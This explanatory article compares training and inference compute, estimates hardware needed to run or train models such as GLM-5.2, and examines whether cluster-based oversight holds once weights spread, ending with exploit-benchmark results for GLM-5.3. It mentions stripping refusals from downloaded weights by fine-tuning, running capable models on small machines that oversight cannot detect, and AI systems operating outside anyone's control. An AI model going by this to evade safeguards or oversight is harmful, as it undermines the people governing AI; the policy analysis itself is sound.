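# Training compute and running compute: how much hardware dangerous AI needs

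## Training a model and running it: two different amounts of computing

AI models such as those behind chatbots and coding agents require computing power both to create and to run. *Training compute* is the total number of operations needed to create a model, and *inference compute* is the number needed each time the finished model is used. Both are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips weeks, while running a finished model on a single task takes a minute fraction of the compute used to train it.

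The difference matters to governments because a cluster of thousands of chips is far easier to find and regulate than a single machine. Several laws and proposals impose duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a fixed amount, called a *compute threshold*. These rules apply to creating a model and don't directly restrict someone who obtains a finished model and runs it. How much that matters depends on how small a machine can run the model.

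### Weights, tokens and the stages of training

A language model consists mainly of its *weights*, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, pieces of about three quarters of an English word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 22.9 billion tokens for 16.2 billion words of web text. The model then calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far.

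Training is the search for good values of the weights, which start out random. In *pre-training*, the long first stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, books and program code through the model. After each batch, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. *Post-training* covers the later stages, which shape skills and behaviour. The developer trains the model on worked examples, then on tasks with a checkable result, such as writing a program that passes its tests, and reinforces whatever led to success. Developers also use post-training to make a model refuse dangerous requests.

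In most current systems the weights stay fixed once training ends, although a system with *continual learning* keeps learning while in use. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can run and alter the model. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes that file for anyone to download. With a *hosted model*, the file stays on the provider's servers and users send in their requests, which the provider can filter and monitor. This filtering and monitoring, along with the model's own refusals, are its *safeguards*. Only the refusals come with a downloaded file, and whoever has the file may be able to remove them by *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model and usually takes a small fraction of the original compute. A developer can also produce a capable model by *distillation*, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger one.

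Running a model, or *inference*, has two phases (Ma and Patterson, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, 2026). First the chips process the whole input at once, then the model produces its output one token at a time. Each new token takes a full pass through the model, and no pass can begin until the previous one has produced its token (*Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, 2026). An answer of a thousand tokens therefore normally takes a thousand passes in sequence. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. This is a form of *inference scaling*, which means improving a model's performance by using more compute while it runs.

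### The two formulas

Kaplan and colleagues supplied the approximations that researchers still use for both amounts:

- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

N is the number of weights that take part in processing a token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

The forward pass takes 2N operations per token because it multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running sum. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or 4N, which brings the total to about 6N per token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the same factor for the backward pass and finds that the forward pass approaches 2N for large models or short texts.

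In the models that Kaplan and colleagues studied, every token passed through every weight. Many large models now have a *mixture-of-experts* design instead. Most of their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. N then counts only the *active parameters*, which are those in the chosen experts plus those that all tokens pass through.

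Dividing the first formula by the second cancels N and leaves 3 × D. Training a model of any size therefore takes as many operations as running it on three times the number of tokens it was trained on.

### A worked example: GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists it at 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and gives 28.5 trillion training tokens for GLM-5, the model on which it builds. The technical report for that earlier model, by the GLM-5 Team (2026), *GLM-5*, breaks the figure down into 27 trillion tokens of pre-training and roughly 1.5 trillion more of "mid-training" on longer documents. The first formula gives

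6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

A current data-centre chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a long training run, well below its advertised peak. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 such chips would perform 4 × 10^18 per second and finish the run in 1.7 million seconds, or about 20 days. A developer with fewer chips would need more time.

Suppose someone gives the finished model a large job of 100 million tokens. The second formula gives 2 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the training compute. At the same useful rate, a single chip could do that arithmetic in under six hours.

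An AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) can realistically process a hundred million tokens on one job, which is more text than a person reads in a lifetime. In *LARK* (2026), a test in which models wrote programs for graphics chips and had to prove them correct, GLM-5.3, a later model on the same base as GLM-5.2, took in an average of 369 million tokens per program. For all the models in the comparison, output was between 0.7 and 2.4 per cent of input. Nearly all the input was the same dialogue, which the agent software sent again at every turn and the chips mostly fetched from stored results instead of processing again. The formula therefore overstates the arithmetic for such a job. Even at the full rate for every token, 369 million tokens would take only about four millionths of the computing used in pre-training.

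Those ratios are for one job, but a popular model handles many. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) notes that the cost of running a model for all its users can equal or exceed the cost of training it. By the 3 × D rule, the two would be equal for GLM-5.2 after about 85 trillion tokens.

### Memory as the limit on running

The obstacle to running a large model is usually memory rather than arithmetic. All 744 billion weights have to be stored where the chips can reach them quickly, because each token uses a different selection of experts. Ma and Patterson write, "Memory capacity determines the minimum hardware to hold a model." The mixture-of-experts design makes the imbalance between memory and arithmetic worse. It lets a developer build a far larger model for a modest increase in training cost, but whoever runs the model needs enough memory for all of it.

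The memory a model needs depends on how many bits each weight takes up. Developers usually publish weights at 16 or 8 bits, and *quantisation* means storing them with fewer, at some risk to quality. At 8 bits, or one byte, 744 billion weights fill 744 GB. At 4 bits they fill 372 GB. Real files are close to these sizes. In *Running GLM-5.2 1M Context on a Single 8×H200 Node* (2026), the cloud company Phala reports 755 GB for the 8-bit version and 368 GB for its own version at about 4 bits. One reason for the small excess at 8 bits is that the published file holds 753 billion numbers, by the research firm SemiAnalysis's count, rather than the headline 744 billion. The chips also need working space, which is included in the minimum chip memory listed by vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models.

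| Bits per weight | Weights alone (744 billion) | File size, Phala | Minimum chip memory, vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,488 GB | – | 1,786 GB |
| 8 | 744 GB | 755 GB | 893 GB |
| about 4 | 372 GB | 368 GB | 558 GB |

A typical laptop has 16 or 32 GB of memory. A server with eight 141 GB Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB, and vLLM lists it as a machine that can hold the 8-bit version. The 16-bit version needs several servers. This also applies to the newer model, because vLLM's *GLM-5.3* page describes the same architecture and eight-chip server.

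Speed matters as well as capacity. To write one token, the chips have to read every active weight from memory, and reading takes longer than calculating. Erdil's simplest model, for a single chip and short texts, puts the time per token at whichever is larger:

- bytes of weights ÷ memory speed
- 2 × N × users served at once ÷ arithmetic speed

Nvidia's H100 chip reads about 3.3 terabytes per second from memory. At 8 bits each, the 40 billion active weights of GLM-5.2 take up 40 GB, so one chip would need 12 milliseconds to read them. The 80 billion operations for a token take 0.2 milliseconds at the useful rate assumed above. Dividing the work among eight chips shortens both times but leaves the ratio at about sixty to one, so the chips are idle most of the time when they serve a single user. If the model had to write all 100 million tokens of the earlier job one by one, eight chips would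 need at least 42 hours, while the arithmetic alone would take 42 minutes.

The same limit applies to cheap hardware. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) calculates it for a model of 1.5 billion parameters on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card that reads 936 GB per second. One pass over the 3 GB of weights takes at least 3.2 milliseconds, which allows about 316 passes per second, though the measured peak was 200.

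Large providers reduce this problem by serving many users together, so that one reading of the weights yields a token for each of them. In Erdil's model, the best number of users is about sixty, given the figures above. A mixture-of-experts model gains less, because sixty users need many different experts. It is also possible to get several tokens per reading for a single user. GLM-5.2 contains a small extra component that guesses several tokens ahead, and the full model checks the guesses in one pass. In Z.ai's tests, which SemiAnalysis reproduces, it accepted about five tokens at a time. These methods ease the limit, but it is unlikely to disappear soon. Ma and Patterson point out that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory speed rose only 17-fold.

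Memory speed also explains why a laptop with too little memory cannot practically run the model from storage. If the 4-bit weights stayed on a flash drive, the laptop would have to read 20 GB for each token. At the 4 GB per second that Ma and Patterson give for a flash card, this takes five seconds per token and well over an hour for a thousand-token answer. Ordinary computer memory is a more realistic alternative to AI chips. Eight 64 GB modules of the kind in their comparison hold 512 GB and together read about 400 GB per second, enough in principle for 20 tokens per second. This setup would require a large workstation, and it would process long inputs very slowly because that task is limited by arithmetic speed.

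Long texts also take more memory. The model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written in a key-value cache, which grows in proportion to the length of the text. GLM-5 compresses each token's entry to 576 numbers per layer. With 78 layers and a million tokens, the longest text GLM-5.2 accepts, the cache still takes up about 47 GB at 8 bits per number, and more if several chips each keep a copy.

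### What the formulas leave out

The 2 × N formula omits *attention*, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Kaplan and colleagues' full formula has a second term for attention, which grows with the length of the text. They dropped this term because it is small when the text has fewer tokens than twelve times the model's width. The width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. GLM-5.2 has a width of 6,144, which would put the limit near 74,000 tokens.

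Its attention works differently from theirs. A component called the indexer scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention step uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. The computing needed for scoring still grows with the length of the text. Based on the dimensions that SemiAnalysis lists, scoring takes roughly 170 billion operations per token at a million tokens, compared with 80 billion for everything in the formula, so each token takes about three times as much computing as the formula estimates. At 100,000 tokens, it takes between a third and a half more than the estimate. The correction for training is modest because Z.ai used 27 of the 28.5 trillion tokens in the first stage, before it moved on to long texts.

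Researchers also disagree about whether N should include the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares three conventions and finds that the choice changes the trend fitted to the same training runs. In GLM-5.2, the tables hold about 2 billion weights, a twentieth of the active total.

Post-training is a more serious omission. The GLM-5 Team describes supervised training, three rounds of reinforcement learning and a final round of distillation, but gives no compute figure for any of them. The 6 × N × D formula also fits reinforcement learning badly, because much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at a task. The GLM-5 system ran more than a thousand attempts at once. Z.ai attributes every gain of GLM-5.3 over GLM-5.2, including its greater skill at hacking, to post-training. An estimate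 that covers only pre-training can therefore miss the computing that produced the most worrying capability.

Experiments that developers try and abandon also use computing. GLM-5's developers tested four kinds of attention designed to need less computing on a model of 9 billion parameters, training each version on 190 billion tokens, and adopted none of them. The four runs took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP by the first formula, or 0.6 per cent of the main run. Developers publish only some of their experiments, so the true share spent on abandoned ones is probably higher.

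The figure of 28.5 trillion tokens is for GLM-5. Z.ai's repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, gives no separate count for GLM-5.2, so 6.8 × 10^24 is best read as a lower estimate of the compute used to train GLM-5.2. Doubling that estimate would widen the gap between training compute and running compute.

### Minimum hardware and dangerous capabilities

*Minimum training hardware* is the smallest set of chips that can create a model with a given capability in a practical time. *Minimum running hardware* is the smallest set that can run such a model usefully. Both definitions involve a judgement about time. If a developer will wait at most half a year, pre-training GLM-5.2 needs about 1,100 of the chips assumed above. Even with enough memory, a single eight-chip server would need 68 years. Its actual memory is too small to hold the weights at 16 bits, and training must also store other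 numbers for each weight.

Running the model takes that one server, or less at 4-bit precision. A training cluster of 1,100 to 10,000 chips is between a hundred and a thousand times as much hardware, whereas the training run took a million times as many operations as one job. The hardware gap is much smaller because a server has to hold the entire model in memory even for the shortest job.

A capability is *dangerous* here if it materially helps someone attempting serious cyber or biological harm, or if it lets an AI system operate on its own outside anyone's control. Both minimums are defined for a capability, not for a particular model. If a smaller model learns to do what GLM-5.2 does, the minimum running hardware for that capability falls below GLM-5.2's 744 GB. The minimum can also rise with the task. A server that writes one usable attack program overnight may be far too slow to search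 thousands of programs for flaws in the same time.

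## Why one training run can supply many small machines

The gap between training hardware and running hardware supports an argument about rules that watch only large clusters:

1. Training a model with a dangerous capability takes a large cluster, which a government can find and inspect.
2. Training produces a file of weights, which its holder can copy at almost no cost.
3. Running a copy takes so little hardware that a government is unlikely to find it.
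4. Once the weights have spread, control over large clusters therefore no longer prevents people from using the capability.

### How far the premises hold

Large training clusters are hard to hide. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that four properties make chips easier to regulate than data, algorithms or skilled staff:

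- Detectability: a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, roughly as much as 20,000 US homes.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- Quantifiability: an inspector can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Concentrated supply: when the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced.

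Smaller clusters are harder to detect. At the same power per chip, the 1,100 chips that could pre-train GLM-5.2 in half a year would draw about 1.4 megawatts, less than many factories use. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding one does not reveal what its chips are computing. If training spread over the internet becomes practical, it would remove the need for a single large site. Some narrow models also need little computing. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took less than 10^23 FLOP, under a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A model that helped to design pathogens might not need a large cluster either.

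The premise about copying is the most secure. GLM-5.2's weights, a 755 GB file, take about 1 hour 40 minutes to download at one gigabit per second, and the original holder loses nothing. A chip, by contrast, can do only one user's work at a time. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have saved, and Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempts to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s as a precedent. But the premise does not show that the weights will get out, which requires a developer to publish them, an employee to leak them or a hacker to steal them.

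Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running a copy of a frontier model would take "perhaps only a few dozen chips". GLM-5.2 needs eight, and a server with eight of them draws about 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. But a single server can handle only a limited number of requests, and a service with thousands of users needs thousands of chips in data centres. Whether a small machine is enough therefore depends on the harm. A single server could produce a pathogen design or a self-spreading computer virus that does widespread damage, but fraud through millions of personal conversations requires a lot of computing.

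The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance is also falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and October 2025. To separate technical progress from competition between sellers, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can host, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year. A lower price per task doesn't necessarily mean that a copy needs less memory. The best models have not become cheaper to run, and the total cost of testing new models stayed flat or rose because they were larger and wrote longer reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this growth in running costs changes what rules on training compute can achieve.

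So the conclusion holds for weights already in circulation, provided that the harm needs little computing. But it does not imply that governments should stop watching clusters. Sastry and colleagues argue that because single copies are so hard to detect, rules on the use of models cannot reliably prevent the worst harms, so governments also have to regulate development. They say control over hardware could let a government see who is training what, steer chips towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules, for instance by limiting how many chips can be linked together.

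They accept that none of this covers someone who runs a few copies of a downloaded model. Part of this gap is deliberate, because they advise governments to leave consumer hardware alone on the grounds that monitoring it would intrude on the private lives of people who pose no risk. They estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

### The model of Pilz, Heim and Brown

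Even if no weights ever leaked, others could eventually train a model with the same capability themselves. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of how this happens. Heim and Pilz also contributed to the paper by Sastry and colleagues, so the two are not independent. The model has two steps:

- compute = f_h(money), where f_h is the amount of computing that a sum of money buys
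- performance = f_a(compute), where f_a is how well current algorithms turn computing into performance

Together they give performance = f_a(f_h(money)), a relationship the paper calls *compute efficiency*. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so the same money buys better performance each year.

This improvement has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that developers, including the richest, can get higher performance from the same budget.

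A made-up example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^27 FLOP at first, and efficiency rises tenfold in each period. A leading developer that can use 10^26 FLOP reaches the capability after one period. A smaller company with 10^24 FLOP needs three periods, and a group of hobbyists with 10^22 needs five. By then, the leader can do with 10^26 FLOP what would have taken 10^31 at the start. The leader therefore reaches each new capability first, including the dangerous ones, and stays ahead while older capabilities spread.

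The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same algorithms and that people can use only models they have trained. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption in turn. Leading developers have widened their lead by raising their spending much faster than others, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4, and by increasingly keeping their methods secret. The lead narrows on tasks where performance is close to its ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, for instance, so a bigger budget now brings almost no advantage on that task. The last assumption matters most for small machines. When a developer publishes its weights, or a thief takes them, the hobbyists in the example get the capability at once instead of waiting the other four periods.

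The rule that the largest developers come first also has an exception. Pilz and colleagues note that specialised models, such as those that predict how a virus interacts with its host, could help with bioweapons without much training compute.

### How much time this gives defenders

In their summary of *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to others the "critical period". They support overseeing large developers because this period gives people time to act. The developer can test its model and warn the government. Defenders can then use the leading model against threats from weaker ones, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them. Even near a performance ceiling, a large developer can run far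 more copies of its model than an attacker can. Governments can also guard the physical inputs to an attack by screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment. Heim and Pilz say that this kind of oversight can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

They doubt that defending with a leading model would be enough in biotechnology. Such a model may be excellent at predicting proteins and still not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. Even if it did, people would have to test, manufacture and distribute the cure. Pilz and colleagues raise a similar worry about models that nobody can control. A developer can hardly use such a model for defence, and a careful developer that refrains from building one only gives others time to catch up. For such cases they suggest that governments prepare ways to restrict development,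 including moratoria on particular lines of research. Defending computer networks is also difficult, because an automated defender may need access to sensitive systems and permission to act without human approval.

Sastry and colleagues ask whether danger depends on a model's absolute capability or on its lead over other models, and much of this depends on the answer. A model skilled enough to guide a novice to a pathogen remains dangerous however good the best models become. Hacking is closer to a contest, in which an attacker's model matters less if defenders have had a better one for a year and have used it.

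The critical period also starts only when somebody notices the capability. Pilz and colleagues warn that people may discover some dangerous skills only after a model is widely available. If the developer has already published the weights by then, defenders get no head start. This is one reason they recommend giving only trusted researchers access to the weights of the most advanced models.

### Minimum training hardware falls too

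The model predicts the order in which developers reach a capability, but not how long the critical period lasts, because its curves have no measured slopes. Estimating that duration requires knowing how fast the training compute needed for a fixed result declines.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Hardware efficiency improved 11-fold over the same period, in line with Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip performance.

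For current language models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then fitted

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b,

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation share a training method and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives e^1.77, or about 6. The compute needed for a given capability thus fell about sixfold a year. The estimate is sensitive to k, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold fall.

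At the central rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^26 ÷ 6^5, or about 10^22 FLOP, in five years. Performing 10^26 FLOP in half a year requires some 16,000 of the chips assumed earlier, while a single eight-chip server could perform 10^22 FLOP in about five weeks. GLM-5's developers ran and then abandoned four experiments with attention that each used about 10^22 FLOP. Training the capability would then need no more hardware than running GLM-5.2 does, and the premise that training needs a large, visible cluster would fail for that capability.

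The starting figure of 10^26 is realistic. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than that. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training and called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

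Cheaper hardware adds to the trend. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, and uses an older estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. It concludes that to keep detecting the same capability, inspectors must monitor more and more hardware or monitor a great deal from the start. It also warns that AI systems could speed up the research that makes training more efficient.

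### Why small training runs may gain less

The extrapolation to 10^22 assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt the assumption.

One estimate found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Researchers later trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and found a total saving of less than tenfold. Other published results accounted for less than another tenfold, bringing the total to under 100-fold at small scale.

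Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the missing factor comes from changes that save more compute as training runs grow. The biggest was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token after another, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. The other change was a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. When Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 2023 budgets, the total efficiency gain reaches 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

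This creates two problems for the five-year calculation. As the compute needed for a capability falls, the training run becomes smaller and each further innovation of this kind saves less, so the yearly factor of six would shrink. Also, much of the measured progress may be a single step, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, whose value grew because developers built larger models. In the paper's calculation, the efficiency of the newest Transformers rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to the LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer is a constant factor of two from the mixture-of-experts design, which means the rate of progress is zero. Small developers already use Transformers, so they cannot gain from that switch again. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on large training runs could slow algorithmic progress, since researchers may not recognise such innovations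 in small experiments.

The paper extrapolates far beyond its own scaling experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters, and it doesn't test new data or post-training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the work behind the sixfold estimate, objects that the paper infers savings at 10^23 FLOP from experiments below 10^18. He also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. His best guess is still that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times.

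Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of the progress comes from data. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public training method and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the period, newer text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer methods cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year. The tests were easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, and the experiment left out synthetic data, which is text written by AI models.

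Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar view from published results, though he says he is not an expert on training language models. He estimates that improvements in the core learning algorithm since the Transformer have produced perhaps a tenfold gain. He checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000. He guesses that the 600-fold saving consists of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the chips and 8× from data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

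| Source | Yearly fall in training compute | Years from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's best guess, Epoch AI | 10× | 4 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 5 |
| Older estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3× | 8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | 12 |
| Byrnes, algorithms and data only | 1.7× | 17 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 20 |

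The two slowest rates come from models at about the level of GPT-2, far below any dangerous capability, and they leave out most of the gains from post-training. The fastest rates come from comparisons among leading models, with few data points. The compute needed for a capability that starts at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall through the whole range. If the factor by which it fell each year declined steadily from six to two on the way down, this would take about eight years.

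For a small group, where the savings come from matters less than whether the group can obtain them. Public collections of filtered text are as easy to copy as weights, and Patel and Han measured the benefit of such text in very small training runs. Data that a company buys from human experts, however, stays with the company. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save even more. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities for 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation works only if someone has already trained the stronger model and the group can collect its outputs. For that reason, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate.

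These waiting times apply to a capability that exists only in closed models. If a developer releases open weights with the same capability, a small group doesn't need to train anything. Open-weight models have tended to trail the leading models by a few months.

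## GLM-5.3: a hacking capability anyone can download

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and published the weights about two weeks later. In September and October, several organisations tested how well the model could write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw in software to make the software do something its makers did not intend, such as run an attacker's code. GLM-5.3 did better on several of these tests than any earlier open-weight model.

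### More post-training on the same base model

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the estimate of 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training applies to both. Yet on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, according to Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3.

The Chinese business newspaper Yicai (2026) describes the extra work as longer training, more varied tasks and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The model practised in *environments*, simulated workspaces where it attempts a task and a grader scores the result. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so AI agents built some of them. The company deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws but did not expect it to improve so much at exploiting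 them, a capability the model card calls "emergent".

Neither Yicai nor the model card gives a compute figure for this stage, and the dates allow a wide range of estimates. In the 59 days between the release of GLM-5.2 and the announcement of GLM-5.3, a cluster of 1,000 of the chips assumed earlier could have performed 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 30 per cent of the pre-training compute. A cluster of 10,000 could have performed three times the pre-training compute. Z.ai may also have started this stage before June.

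Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety controls. During that time only trusted partners had access. After the release, Z.ai's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and listed 37 quantised versions. The download count probably includes many repeat downloads, so fewer people have a copy.

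### Hardware for the full model and for Flash

Like GLM-5.2, the full model runs on a server with eight H200 chips. Anthropic's costs for altering the model imply a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour, so renting the server costs about $16 an hour, or less than $400 a day.

Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, dates its weights to 26 August. vLLM gives settings for running Flash on eight H200s or on four chips. Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, offers much smaller files:

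| Version of Flash | File size | Accuracy kept in choosing the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 642 GB | 100% |
| about 3-bit | about 154 GB | 87% |
| about 1-bit | 93 GB | 71% |

Unsloth recommends 102 GB of memory for the smallest version and 128 GB for the 3-bit one. The 3-bit file looks too large for 128 GB, so a machine with that much memory would probably have to keep part of the model on a graphics card or a drive.

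Even the full model can run on an expensive home computer, though slowly. Unsloth's guide to GLM-5, which has the same number of parameters, describes a 241 GB version that fits on a Mac with 256 GB of memory. The Hugging Face user SlavikF ran GLM-5.2 at about 3 bits per parameter on a gaming card and 384 GB of ordinary memory, and got 4 tokens per second (*Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5*).

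When Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3, the model used an average of 11.3 million tokens before it reached the lowest of five stages towards a working exploit. By the 2 × N formula, this is 9 × 10^17 FLOP, about one part in 7.5 million of the pre-training compute. If the model's own writing made up 0.7 to 2.4 per cent of the tokens, as in the LARK test of program writing, SlavikF's machine would need between 5 and 19 hours for the writing, plus time to read the input. A patient attacker could therefore feasibly produce one exploit on this machine, but not search through thousands of programs.

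A compressed copy may also be worse at hacking. Slightly worse token choices can add up over a task with hundreds of steps, and Unsloth's accuracy figures do not measure that effect. The company Irregular ran its tests on the officially released weights.

### How the testers scored the model

Z.ai and three outside testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript programs in web pages. The model submits code, and a grading program runs it and records what it achieves. An attempt earns up to 16 points, and full marks require *arbitrary code execution*, meaning the attacker can make V8 run any code they choose.

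Anthropic published its results on 29 September. About five months earlier, it had announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and given it only to selected defenders, because the model could build complete exploits on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar skills are now available to attackers. According to their figures, as set out by the technology blogger Vonk (2026) in *Open weights, no brakes*, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts are treated as independent, chance alone would often produce a difference of ten, so a difference of six doesn't show which model is better.

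Anthropic's second test had 100 tasks based on open-source projects. Each task required the model to take full control of the order in which a program runs its instructions. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

Anthropic's researchers also tried realistic attacks on targets in isolated test environments. One researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working series of exploits with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40. These sessions are closer to real attacks than the benchmarks are, but there were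 only two, and an expert chose the targets.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it gains if governments and customers come to see open weights as dangerous. Vonk points this out and notes that the report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already published an assessment on 17 September. According to Vonk, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but placed it about four months behind the best US models on a combined measure. On ExploitBench, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 61.1 per cent and the best US model 100 per cent. On ExploitGym, a larger set of exploit tasks, the scores were 9.4 and 44.4 per cent.

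| Tester | Scoring on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | complete exploits only, every attempt counts | 12% | Mythos Preview 14% |
| CAISI | partial credit, best of three attempts | 61.1% | best US model 100% |
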